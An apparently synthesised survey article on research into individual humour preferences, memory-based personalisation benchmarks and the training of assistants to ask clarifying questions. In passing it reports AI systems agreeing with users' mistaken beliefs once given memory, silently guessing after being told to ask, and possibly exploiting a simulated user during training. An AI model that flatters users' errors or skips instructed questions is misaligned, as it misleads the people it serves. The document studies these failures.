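The fine-tuned model beat the average expert and came close to the best, Bob Mankoff, who created the contest. Each expert judged only 50 pairs of each kind, so small differences in the table mean little. More importantly, the experts were doing a different task. They were asked to pick the funnier caption and were scored on how often they agreed with the readers, whereas the model had trained on thousands of those readers' preferences. Experts who were trying to predict the readers' choices might have scored higher.

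### Why the crowd's favourite may not be hers

The experts' scores also show that a crowd's taste can be a poor guide to an individual's. If the average expert agrees with the readers on 61.6% of the harder pairs, a system that perfectly predicted the readers' ranking would pick that expert's favourite only 61.6% of the time. The fine-tuned model performs at expert level on the contest, matching the readers 63.2% of the time. If its errors are unrelated to the expert's disagreements with the readers, it would pick the expert's favourite in 0.632 × 0.616 + 0.368 × 0.384, or about 53%, of cases, barely better than the 50% expected by chance.

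The experts agreed with each other on 68% of the harder pairs, more often than they agreed with the readers, so they may share some tastes that readers lack. Other audiences differ too. For a joke-writing competition, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026, *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*) trained programs to predict which of two jokes people would prefer, using data from Reddit voters, paid raters and visitors to a joke-comparison site. The programs compared jokes on 17 features, such as wordplay and dark humour.

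The programs were right 64 to 83% of the time on the audience they had learned from and 51 to 72% of the time on other audiences. The program trained on Reddit votes fell from 83% to 52% with the paid raters, where guessing would get 50%. Differences in taste don't explain all of that drop, because Reddit votes also depend on when people see a joke. The program trained on the paid raters predicted Reddit's votes (72%) better than the paid raters' own (64%), so some audiences are also harder to predict than others. Even so, Tikhonov and Ivanov won the English and Chinese parts of the competition by generating 50 jokes per task and using a program to choose among them.

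The oldest large record of individual differences comes from Jester, a joke recommender built at the University of California, Berkeley, and described by its creators in a 2001 publication. According to *SimBench* (2025), Jester's users were volunteers who rated jokes from −10 to 10. In *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) reanalysed ratings from 11,067 of these users, along with other people's ratings of faces, artworks and photographs. Jokes' average ratings correlated at only 0.34 with an individual's ratings, the lowest figure in any of the datasets. For the attractiveness of faces, the correlation was 0.59 in one large dataset. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.34 means that the average ratings put two jokes in the same order as an individual would about 61% of the time, which is similar to the figures for the experts and the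 harder captions.

Some of the variation must be noise, since people don't rate the same joke identically every time. But Higashi found that using 20 of a person's ratings significantly improved predictions of that person's other ratings, which wouldn't happen if people differed only at random. A model that allowed for opposite tastes did hardly better than one in which people only gave different weight to the same qualities, though Higashi warns that this comparison can't rule out opposite tastes. Even two people who both enjoy wordplay and absurdity will often disagree about which of two jokes is funnier if one cares mainly about wordplay and the other mainly about absurdity.

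A program trained on pooled votes cannot represent individual taste. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study that includes 76 million votes on jokes, makes this explicit. Its formula divides a preference into what a program can check, what written criteria can describe, what only a model trained on examples can pick up, and a remainder that combines personal preference with noise. That is reasonable for predicting which joke will be popular, but the remainder includes what matters most to a viewer with unusual taste.

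### Learning one judge's sense of humour

A system needs evidence about a person to choose for them. *Jokes Aside* (2026) credits Gultchin and colleagues (2019) with an early method that averaged the embeddings of words a person found funny to predict which other words they would like. Higashi's approach needed only 20 ratings but generalized weakly to unfamiliar jokes. That would be a serious limit for an assistant that writes its own jokes, since nobody has rated them.

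Language models can read a new joke, so they might do better. In *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations*, Benomar, Al Marjani and colleagues (2026) gave three Mistral models a written summary of a Jester user's past ratings and asked them to predict that user's ratings of other jokes. They wanted to find out which of two jokes people like more on average while asking fewer people. After correction against some real ratings, the individual predictions reduced the number of people needed, by up to 30% in the best cases across the study's datasets. Pooling the predictions to guess which item would win helped with films but could do harm with jokes. The study measured how well the predictions help estimate an average, not how often they identify the joke a particular user would prefer.

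Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, tested the prediction of a single judge more directly, but the judge was another language model. Claude Opus 4.5 had to predict which of two cards GPT-4o would find funnier. The researchers used the family edition of the game and kept only the 244 cases in which the two models consistently preferred opposite cards. They set aside 97 as examples and tested Claude on the other 147:

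| What Claude received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| A request to pick the funnier card | 0.7% |
| An instruction to pick what the judge would prefer | 19.0% |
| The same, plus the judge's name | 25.9% |
| 97 of the judge's past choices | 72.8% |
| Those choices with the judge's reasons | 82.3% |

Telling Claude who the judge was helped only a little, as with the personas in the caption contest. Showing it the judge's past choices helped far more, and including the reasons for those choices added almost ten points. Winter and Lakhany argue that a reason, such as a liking for absurdity, carries over to new jokes better than the choice alone. If the same is true of people, a viewer who says why she laughed at a film tells an assistant more about her taste than one who only clicks "like".

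The result may have a simpler explanation. Because the two models disagreed in every case, Claude could have scored almost 100% by always picking the card it found less funny. The 97 examples may have taught it to do this, in addition to teaching it what GPT-4o likes. There were also only 32 punchline cards, so each appeared about six times in the examples, and Claude could have learned which cards GPT-4o favours. Adding cases where the two models agree, and punchlines that are missing from the examples, would show how much Claude had learned about GPT-4o's taste.

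GPT-4o's preferences were also easier to infer than a person's would be. Winter and Lakhany excluded every case in which its preference was inconsistent, whereas some viewers would prefer a different joke the next day. The model gave a reason for all 97 choices, which few viewers would do to get a better comedy recommendation.

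## Benchmarks: how assistants handle missing details and stored preferences

An assistant with memory has a record of its user's preferences, as Claude had a record of GPT-4o's past choices, but that record fills in only some of the details missing from a request. The assistant has to ask about the rest and recognise which stored preferences don't apply to the current request. Benchmarks test both skills.

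### What people leave out

Test requests should leave out the details that real people leave out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* bases its omissions on those of three junior researchers, who spent two weeks asking a research agent questions from their own work. When an answer didn't satisfy them, they rewrote the question and asked again until one did. In 176 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The first question lacked scope, such as a period, place or population, in 45% of these cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. Because every case began with an unsatisfactory answer, these figures don't show how often people leave out details in general.

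The team then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave the complete and stripped versions to three research agents. Two of the agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, are fairly small models trained for research, and the third was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each answer by how well it answered the complete question. On ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions, removing all three kinds of information lowered the agents' average scores by 60 to 65%.

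The agents' citations did not get noticeably worse when details were missing. About half of the documents that DR Tulu cited supported its claims, with or without the details. For GPT-5.4, the share went from 71% to 69%, a difference that could be chance. Checking the citations would not have revealed the problem, because the agents supported their claims about as well as usual but answered a different question. For example, one question asked about treating bleeding after tonsil surgery with an inhaled drug. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about people coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

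When a question didn't state its scope, more of the agents' search words came from outside the question, their earlier searches, and the documents they had found. The team attributes these words to what the models learned in training, which suggests that the substitute details came from there too.

The agents rarely asked for clarification. GPT-5.4 did so on 13 to 18% of the fully stripped questions, and the other two on at most 2%. In three of four conditions, agents that stated an assumption lost more points than agents that showed no sign of noticing a gap. Agents probably notice large gaps more easily, and large gaps lower scores more whatever the agent does, so this result doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful.

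Removing preferences lowered scores less than removing scope or technical terms. The drop was often too small to distinguish from chance, partly because only 150 questions contained a preference to remove, compared with 477 that contained a scope. Sample size doesn't explain why the average drop was smaller, though. That probably depends more on the kind of preference removed. A typical preference was for a detailed comparison of several note-taking plugins. An agent without that information still looks for the right plugins, and removing preferences didn't significantly change where the search words came from. An answer in the wrong format would also lose few points if the scoring criteria mostly list facts that a good answer should contain.

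A viewer's taste in comedy determines which films to look for, so leaving it out of a request for something funny is closer to leaving out the scope.

### What to infer and what to ask

The research agents had no record of the user, so they couldn't be expected to know her preferences. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a record and divides the missing details into those an agent can infer from the user's history and those only the user can supply.

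The agents operate a simulated iPhone with 26 mock apps, which belongs to an invented person called Jordan Avery. They receive a log of 3,051 events from Avery's past, such as restaurant bookings, payments and messages. They can also ask Avery questions. Claude Sonnet 5 plays Avery and answers only what they ask. One of the 130 tasks is to book Avery's usual restaurant for tomorrow. The log shows which restaurant that is, but the agent can learn the time and the number of guests only by asking Avery.

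A task counts as a success only if the agent completes every action and gets every detail right. Two further scores show whether it asked about the right things:

recall = ask-only details the agent asked about ÷ all ask-only details

precision = ask-only details the agent asked about ÷ all its requests for information

If the agent asks which restaurant Avery wants and at what time, it has asked about one of the two ask-only details, so its recall is 50%. One of its two requests was necessary, so its precision is also 50%. Asking about the time twice would lower precision further. Ning and colleagues add up the counts across all tasks before calculating recall and precision.

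| Agent | Actions completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Recall | Precision | Tasks fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 65.8% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 60.4% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 75.0% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 70.6% | 30.0% |
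| Claude Sonnet 5, told to clarify first | 82.0% | 73.9% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 42.5% | 53.8% |

The agents operated the phone well but often made the wrong choices for Avery. The best of the seven tested, Claude Opus 5, completed 92% of the actions but fewer than half of the tasks. Tasks contained an average of 0.89 details that the agents could learn only by asking, yet the agents asked just 0.08 to 0.35 questions per task, even though they were instructed to ask instead of guessing. When they did ask, their questions were clear and easy to answer.

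Ning and colleagues examined the failures of two agents. Sometimes an agent missed that it had a choice to make. Asked to book a trip with no dates given, one accepted the dates that the app had filled in. In other cases the agent noticed the choice and guessed, as when it booked a car for at most four people because Avery was riding "with friends", though there were five of them. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, often considered in its reasoning whether to ask, then argued for guessing instead. Agents also misread the log. One started recording a run as Avery's usual morning workout, though Avery had switched to cycling in the past month.

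Agents asked 2.3 times as many questions when Avery's preferred option was unavailable. They seem to respond better to a visible obstacle than to a missing detail. A request for something funny never creates such an obstacle, because the system can play any comedy.

The benchmark probably exaggerates how often silent defaults cause harm. Where possible, the details that agents could learn only by asking were chosen to differ from the apps' default values, so that agents could not succeed by luck. In real use, a default of two guests will often be right.

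Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to identify and ask about gaps before starting raised its success rate from 39% to 54%. Its recall rose from 26% to 85%, but most of its requests were now unnecessary. It asked about 1.13 more questions per task, or roughly eight for each additional success. The extra questions are worthwhile if a wrongly booked table would bother the user more than eight questions would. The test can't show whether it would, because the user is simulated. Ning and colleagues checked 89 of the simulated user's answers and found that 86 were accurate and limited to what the agent had asked. But the simulated user is unusually easy to question, because it knows exactly what it wants and never gets impatient or gives up halfway.

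A longer history did not make the agents better at asking. With the 50 most relevant events from the log, Qwen3.8-27B got 63% of the inferable details right, up from 35% with no history. The full log brought no further gain. But as the model received more history, its recall of ask-only details fell from 34% to 21%, and it asked fewer questions, both necessary and unnecessary. Similarly, an assistant with a detailed record of a viewer's taste in comedy could be less likely to ask who is watching with her.

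### When to ignore a stored preference

Over-personalisation, the misuse of stored preferences, is the opposite failure. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, describes it as a central challenge now that companies are bringing such assistants to real users. Its tests include outdated preferences and ones the user has told the assistant to remove.

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called RPEval, which uses three labels for how a user's preference should affect an assistant's answer. The assistant should *ignore* a preference that would not improve the answer, such as a liking for the colour blue when someone wants a reading list. It should *support* the answer with a preference that helps but isn't essential, such as a taste for spicy food when someone wants a restaurant. A preference should *dominate* when violating it would make the answer wrong, such as a vegetarian's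 diet when they order dinner. A viewer's love of dark comedy could take any of the three labels, depending on who else is watching.

In the simplest test, a model receives one preference and one request and picks a label. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each true label.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |
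| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |

People correctly ignored an irrelevant preference 86% of the time, while GPT-5 did so 12% of the time. The models did badly even though they were instructed to judge whether each preference applied. When there were several preferences, people labelled all of them correctly for 73% of requests, and no model did so for more than 6%. Small error rates compound across preferences. If an assistant judges each of five preferences correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

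The comparison somewhat favours people, because the test excludes cases on which reasonable people differ. GPT-4.1 wrote the requests and then preferences to fit each label. Two annotators labelled the items without seeing the intended answers. When they disagreed with an intended answer, they read GPT-4.1's reasons, and the item stayed only if they accepted that they had been wrong. This filtering is unlikely to explain a 74-point gap, though.

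In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a user who enjoys challenging routes asked for a family drive suitable for children. GPT-4.1 still suggested three kilometres of unpaved road and a hike on an unrestored section of the Great Wall.

### Whether stronger models do worse

Feng and colleagues report that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, and suggest that these models attend more to everything in the conversation, including what they should disregard.

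The paper's own figures only partly support this. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, which did worse than DeepSeek-V3. But Qwen2.5-7B, the small model in the group, did worst. Its high score for "support" and low scores for the other two labels suggest that it chose "support" almost regardless of the request. The four models come from three companies and also differ in many ways besides capability.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* claims that agents with higher scores on complete questions generally lose more points when details are removed, but these agents also have more points to lose. On ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 had the lowest score on complete questions and lost the largest share of it. On ScholarQA-Bench, another of the benchmarks, it had the highest score and lost the least.

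*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) had ten newer models write formal messages for users with stored style preferences. Some preferences suited the message, such as bold formatting in a letter to the tax office, but others, such as a humorous tone, did not. One model headed a loan application "Turning a Plot Twist into a Comeback".

Gemini 3 Pro applied 86% of the unsuitable preferences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied 53% and GPT-5.2 applied 41%, although all three applied between 87% and 89% of the suitable ones. Mistral 7B, the oldest and smallest model that Yoon and colleagues discuss, applied only half of the suitable preferences and 38% of the unsuitable ones. They conclude that models which follow preferences more faithfully also misapply them more. Mistral 7B's results fit that conclusion, but the differences among the three stronger models don't.

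Step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem either. When Yoon and colleagues compared versions of the same model with and without it, the versions with reasoning used both suitable and unsuitable preferences more often.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models from 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3. Each of its 1,227 test pairs places the same stored preference and request in two situations, and the preference should guide the answer in only one of them. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. In one situation the user has plenty of credit, and in the other only enough for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 recommended hand-poured coffee in the first situation, but in the second it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

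The models used the preference in both situations in 71 to 92% of pairs, and both answers were suitable in only 4 to 18%. The models did better when they chose from four ready-made replies, getting both situations right in 24 to 66% of pairs. For instance, Claude Opus 5 picked the urn coffee when it was on the list. An assistant might therefore do better if it drafts several recommendations and chooses among them, as long as at least one draft doesn't use the preference.

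The free-writing scores come from a strict test, in which a pair fails if the assistant relies on the preference in the wrong situation, even implicitly. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered one option for each situation, such as one film for watching alone and another for watching with company. An assistant that is unsure who is watching could reasonably give that answer.

The problem persists in models from the second half of 2026, but the evidence doesn't show that capability makes it worse. The benchmarks differ too much to reveal a trend across their scores, and within *BenchPreS*, the differences in misuse between strong models are larger than any trend with capability. How a company trains a model to treat stored preferences may matter more than how capable the model is.

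### How irrelevant facts reach the answer

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause by testing six models with several memory systems, which store facts about a user and retrieve some of them for each request. They distinguish three kinds of over-personalisation: bringing in irrelevant facts, agreeing with the user's mistaken beliefs, and giving much the same answer to different questions.

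Adding a memory system lowered a model's score by 26 to 61%. Part of that drop was inevitable, because a model with no memory has no personal facts to bring in, so it scored almost 100% on irrelevance without having to judge which facts were relevant. The scores for agreeing with mistakes are more informative, because a model can agree with a mistake whether or not it has a memory. When a question contained a factual error related to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting the error was 81% without a memory and between 38% and 44% with one.

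Hu and colleagues trace over-personalisation to three steps:

1. The memory system retrieves something even when nothing it holds is relevant. Most of the facts it returned for unrelated questions bore little resemblance to the question.
2. The model gives the retrieved facts too much weight. When a language model writes, it assigns each earlier word a number, called attention, that governs how much the word influences the next one. The average word from memory received more than twice as much attention as the average word of the user's question.
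3. The model then works the facts into its answer without first deciding whether they belong there.

Feng and colleagues found a similar effect in word probabilities. When a user who liked lively gatherings asked for a present for a cat, words like "reunion" and "lively" became more probable, and the suggestions shifted towards a party.

The attention figures suggest, but don't prove, that attention causes the misuse, since a model might attend closely to a fact and still not use it in its answer. A better test would be to reduce the attention and check whether the answers improve.

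Better retrieval alone can't fix this. Hu and colleagues included questions that sound related to a user's interests but aren't about them. For these questions, one memory system returned facts that were about 80% similar to the question, and the models' scores fell sharply. Suggesting fast music for sleep is this kind of error.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is an instruction to use only the preferences that suit the task. In Yoon and colleagues' test of formal messages, this instruction cut Gemini 3 Pro's use of unsuitable preferences from 86% to 13%, and its use of suitable ones by only four points. GPT-5.2's use of unsuitable preferences fell less, from 41% to 22%. These cases were easy because the researchers kept only preferences that clearly did or didn't suit the task. A preference for jokes, for example, clearly doesn't suit a letter to a court. Lu and colleagues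 tested subtler situations. A stricter instruction reduced misuse when models chose from ready-made replies, but models that wrote their own answers still tended to apply the preference in both situations.

Feng and colleagues report that their Level 2 method, which considers why the user chose her words before using her preferences, resolved about 80% of bad cases from a large commercial assistant. It treated 83% of the individual preferences correctly and got every preference right for 73% of requests. An ordinary prompt already achieved 55% and 48% on the same cases, because the researchers had selected requests that one particular system got wrong, and a different system will get some of them right without any special method. The method itself therefore added about 25 to 28 percentage points, which is still large. On RPEval's harder requests with several preferences, it raised the share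 handled entirely correctly from 1% to 24%. It needs about twice as much computation as ordinary step-by-step prompting.

In the same test, a simple reminder to judge whether preferences applied produced much worse results than the ordinary prompt, with every preference right for only 13% of requests. Yoon and colleagues' instruction had the opposite effect, so a developer can't assume that any sensible-sounding reminder will help. Perhaps some reminders draw the model's attention to preferences it would otherwise have overlooked.

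A third approach changes how the stored facts are laid out. Assistants commonly receive them as one long list. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a model sort the facts, without changing them, under headings such as health, employment and finance, and let it add its own headings. They used PersistBench, a benchmark by Pulipaka and colleagues that measures leakage, the use of a fact from one area of life in an unrelated one.

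Across seven models, the headings reduced leakage by an average of 8.8 percentage points, from about 56% of cases to 47%. The assistants also became slightly better at using relevant facts. The headings barely affected how often the assistants agreed with a user's mistaken beliefs, which remained at about 95%.

Sorting works best when the fact and the request belong to clearly different areas. It can keep someone's divorce out of their tax advice. It would help less with a viewer who loves dark comedy but also has family film nights, because both facts come under "personal" and the assistant could still use the wrong one. The test also used at most about 16 stored facts per request, while a long-term user may have hundreds.

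Hannoon and colleagues also tested a similarity cutoff, which gives the model only facts that closely resemble the request. The cutoff reduced leakage far more than the headings did, but made the assistant miss most of the useful facts. Hu and colleagues found a milder version of this trade-off when they had models filter or condense the retrieved facts before answering.

| Remedy | Misuse of stored facts | Useful personalisation |
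|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be selective (Yoon and colleagues) | Unsuitable preferences applied: 41–86% before, 13–41% after | Suitable preferences applied: down 1–4 points |
| Reasoning about the user's wording (Feng and colleagues) | Requests with every preference handled correctly: 48% before, 73% after | Slightly more relevant preferences missed |
| Headings by area of life (Hannoon and colleagues) | Leakage: 56% before, 47% after | Failures to use relevant facts: 23% before, 21% after |
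| Similarity cutoff (Hannoon and colleagues) | Leakage: 56% before, 24% after | Failures to use relevant facts: 23% before, 71% after |
| Filtering or condensing facts (Hu and colleagues) | Score improved by up to 20% | Score for recalling facts about the user fell by up to 8.5% |

The rows come from different tests, so the effect sizes aren't comparable. The right-hand column is more useful to a developer. Headings and a good instruction are easy to add, and nothing in the results suggests that a developer has to choose between them. Hannoon and colleagues combined headings with protective instructions and found a small further reduction in leakage.

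### People judging answers based on their own memories

In all these tests, someone other than the user decided which preferences were relevant. For example, a benchmark designer might decide that an invented user who likes dark comedy wants something gentle for the family, but a real family might enjoy the dark comedy.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compiled profiles from their ChatGPT histories and added recent events. They then compared pairs of answers to questions they had really asked. The same model wrote both answers, one with access to nine relevant items from the person's profile and one without. Each person saw the 15 questions for which memory had changed the answer most.

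With an ordinary instruction to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. The rest were ties. When the instruction encouraged the model to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. With a cautious instruction, people preferred the answer with memory slightly more often, 43.3% to 40.6%.

The overall result under the ordinary instruction was nearly tied, but the models differed widely. People preferred the answers with memory from Claude Opus 5 (48% to 37%) and GPT-5.2 (44% to 35%), but strongly preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it (60% to 31%). Memory can therefore improve answers, depending on how a model uses it. An older Gemini model also had the highest rate of misuse in Yoon and colleagues' test, which suggests that people notice the kind of misuse their benchmark measured.

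Model judges were poor at predicting these choices. A language model that saw the question, the memories and both answers picked the person's favourite 59.6% of the time when the person had a clear preference, and the judges favoured answers with memory much more often than people did. Almost all the other benchmarks also rely on model judges, but most of those judges have an easier task. They check whether an answer contains a particular preference or detail, and the benchmark already specifies whether it should. Yoon and colleagues' judge agreed with people on 89% of such decisions, and Ning and colleagues' on 96%. Model judges are therefore much more reliable at checking whether a recommendation mentions a viewer's love of satire than at predicting whether she would have wanted it mentioned.

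The team used people's choices to build a better judge, a reward model that takes memory into account. A language model first compared pairs of answers with the choices people had made and proposed reasons for them. In one run this gave 12 features, three of which concerned memory, such as whether the answer made unwarranted assumptions about the person. For each new pair, a language model or a simple count measures how the two answers differ on each feature. A formula then combines the differences:

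P(person prefers the answer with memory) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₂x₁₂))

Each x is the difference on one feature, each w is that feature's learned weight, and b is a constant. The formula correctly predicted 72.8% of clear preferences for people whose choices were not used in training.

People's own inconsistency limits how high that figure could go. When ten participants repeated some of their judgments three days later, they chose the same side in 34 (74%) of the 46 cases where they originally had a strong preference. If a person picks the answer they usually prefer with probability a, two judgments agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this to 0.74 gives an a of about 0.85, so even perfect knowledge of someone's usual preferences would predict only about 85% of their judgments. With only ten people this is a rough estimate, but it puts the new judge about halfway between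 the ordinary one and the maximum.

The formula predicts which answer people will prefer, but a developer would have to train an assistant with it to find out whether that improves the answers. It also uses the same weights for everyone. If one viewer likes an assistant to mention her favourite satires and another finds it intrusive, the formula makes the same prediction for both when the answers differ in the same way.

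## Experiments on clarifying questions and comparative feedback

When Ning and colleagues told an agent to clarify first, it asked about most of the missing details, but more than half of its requests for clarification were unnecessary. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep, Maes and Singh trained an assistant on simulated users to work out which questions are worth asking, then tested it on people. They used image requests because a picture has many details and a program can check which ones the assistant recovered.

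### Training on missing details

The team started with long, human-written descriptions of photographs. A language model split each description into separate details, at least 20 per photograph. The team hid between 1 and 15 of these, favouring the important ones, and had a model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. For a photograph of a yellow caution sign, the request mentioned the sign, its pole and two birds, but left out the horse and buggy on the sign, the blue sky and six other details.

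The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, saw only the request and asked questions one at a time. A second model played the user. It had the full description, but its instructions were to answer only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture, and another model checked that for each hidden detail:

reward = hidden details in the assistant's description ÷ all hidden details

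If the assistant recovered six of the eight details about the caution sign, its reward was 0.75.

The assistant made 32 attempts at each request. Training reinforced what it did in attempts that scored above the average of the 32 and discouraged what it did in the others. This comparison keeps lucky guesses from earning much credit. If the assistant guesses in nearly every attempt that the sky is blue, the guess raises the average almost as much as it raises each score. But if it asks a question that uncovers the horse and buggy in only a few attempts, those attempts score higher than the rest.

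The team tested the assistant on 78 new requests, with one question for each hidden detail:

| Hidden details recovered | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.8% | 27.7% |
| After training | 13.6% | 78.2% |

Training did not make the assistant better at guessing, so the gain came from its questions.

The assistant learned what to ask better than it learned when to stop. When it chose how many questions to ask, it asked too few and recovered fewer details. The team also trained a version on simulated users who ran out of patience, expecting it to ask its most valuable questions first. With impatient users, this version recovered 65.9% of the details, slightly less than the 69.1% recovered by the version trained on patient users.

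Some of the gain came from asking broader questions. The simulated user had instructions to give one detail at a time, yet 31% of its answers to the trained assistant contained two or more hidden details. The assistant had asked specifically for 18% of the details in those answers and had named just the topic, such as the background, for another 81%. The team argues that the assistant wasn't simply exploiting the simulator, since the simulator volunteered only 1% of the details. But a program that has the whole description can answer a broad question more easily than a person can.

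### The trial with people

The team then ran a preregistered trial with 76 participants, who each completed three rounds with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one. In each of the 456 rounds, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a picture like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. An image generator then drew the picture once. The team offered participants a bonus for close matches to give them a reason to keep answering.

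| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 533.7 seconds | 439.9 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final picture with one drawn from the participant's first request, using a program's similarity score, where 1 means identical. The trained assistant's questions improved the match about twice as much, but both gains were small. Participants' first requests were already detailed, with a median of 74 words, so they left less for questions to uncover than the simulated requests did. Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that higher similarity scores don't show that people were more satisfied.

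The trained assistant had a clear advantage in rounds where people answered three to five questions, and no detectable advantage in rounds where they answered zero or one. This fits the simulated result, but people chose how many questions to answer, so the rounds may have differed in other ways.

Participants answered fewer questions but read and wrote more. After statistical adjustment, the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and participants' answers about 17 words longer. The untrained assistant tended to ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statue was Roman or Greek, while the trained one more often asked what the background or foreground should include.

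It is unclear how much of the time saved came from people making less effort. The trained assistant generated about half as much text per round, counting the reasoning that users don't see, so people may have spent less time waiting. They may also have stopped sooner because they felt they had said enough, as the team suspects, or because they found long answers tiring, but the team didn't ask them.

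The main limit of the trial is that participants had the target image in front of them, so they could answer every question by looking at it. A viewer who wants "something funny" may have no particfilm in mind, so she has nothing to check when an assistant asks what the humour should be like. If it asks who is watching, she can see the answer, much as the participants could. The result therefore supports asking about the occasion more than asking about her sense of humour.

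### When the user has no answer yet

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, tested how often people can state a preference when asked. They had 25 people imagine shopping for a sweater and asked them about ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, a person could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation.

Everyone needed help with at least one feature, even though sweaters are a familiar product. The features that caused trouble differed from person to person. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples, and in 75% after an explanation. However, the researchers counted any stated preference as a success, so the study doesn't show that people would have kept that preference or liked the sweater better.

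The same team built a benchmark with simulated users who can't state a preference until the assistant brings it up in a suitable way. In the film part, for example, a simulated viewer can usually name a genre when asked, but needs to see a film described as a slow burn before she knows whether she wants one. The assistant talks with her for up to five turns and recommends five films, and she picks one. Of the five models, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 mini did best on films, leading her to the right one 46% of the time. That rose to 63% when the researchers replaced its descriptions of example films with complete ones.

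The other models had different weaknesses. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked users to confirm things they had already said. When one simulated viewer requested a film with an "ensemble team vibe", GPT-5.2 asked how strictly to take each part of the request, including whether comedy was "actually desired". None of the models offered explanations unprompted. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The researchers also used a real person's past ratings to infer what each simulated viewer could answer, without checking with that person.

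An assistant can also help by offering contrasting options. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverLLM*, trained small models to offer such options while a user is still vague, and to refine one version once she becomes clearer. They used simulated users whose wishes run from general to specific. A simulated user might know she wants a poem about an animal, but realise that it should be about a pet only when she reads a draft about a dog. Before then, she couldn't answer if the assistant asked what type of pet the poem should be about.

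In simulated creative writing, the best model scored 45.2 for the share of hidden wishes it uncovered, against 39.0 for the same model with only a prompt to help users explore. The simulator's rules partly favor offering options over asking open questions, because its users can't answer an open question about a wish they haven't yet discovered.

There is less evidence from real people. Kim and colleagues had 75 people write a story, poem or essay with a trained, untrained or prompted assistant. Of those who used the trained assistant, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the untrained one and 72% for the prompted one. If the groups were equal in size, 84% and 80% differ by one person. People reached high satisfaction earlier with the trained assistant, but some found its options overwhelming.

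### Asking for something funnier

When a viewer chooses between films, the system learns which one she prefers, but not what she would change about it. In active critiquing, the system also asks about changes, such as whether she would like something funnier or less funny than the few films it shows her. Göpfert and colleagues' simulated viewers offered such critiques without being asked. Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, worked out how a system can choose which critique to ask for.

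Their system keeps a range of possible tastes for each viewer, with a probability for each. It measures funniness along a direction in the embeddings, as Göpfert and colleagues do. To interpret an answer, it assumes that the viewer compares the films on the screen with an imaginary ideal film:

P("funnier") = Φ((funniness of her ideal film − average funniness of the films shown) ÷ σ)

The function Φ converts the difference into a probability. It gives 0.5 when the difference is zero, 0.84 when it is one σ, and nearly 1 when it is much larger than σ. The number σ measures how inconsistent her answers are.

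Suppose the system thinks her ideal film has a funniness of either 2 or 0.5, with equal probability, and σ is 1. It shows her films with an average funniness of 1. If her ideal is 2, she says "funnier" with probability 0.84. If her ideal is 0.5, she says it with probability 0.31. When she says "funnier", the probability that her ideal is 2 rises from 0.5 to 0.84 ÷ (0.84 + 0.31), or about 0.73.

The films on the screen determine how much the system learns. If it showed her war dramas with an average funniness of −2, she would almost certainly say "funnier" whichever ideal she had, and the probability would stay at about 0.5. The system therefore generates possible questions, each combining a set of films with an attribute, and estimates the value of information for each one before choosing.

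A question that reveals a lot may still put films on the screen that she doesn't want. Since she might decide to watch one of them, the system also gives credit for showing films she is likely to enjoy:

score of a question = γ × value of information + (1 − γ) × expected enjoyment of the films shown

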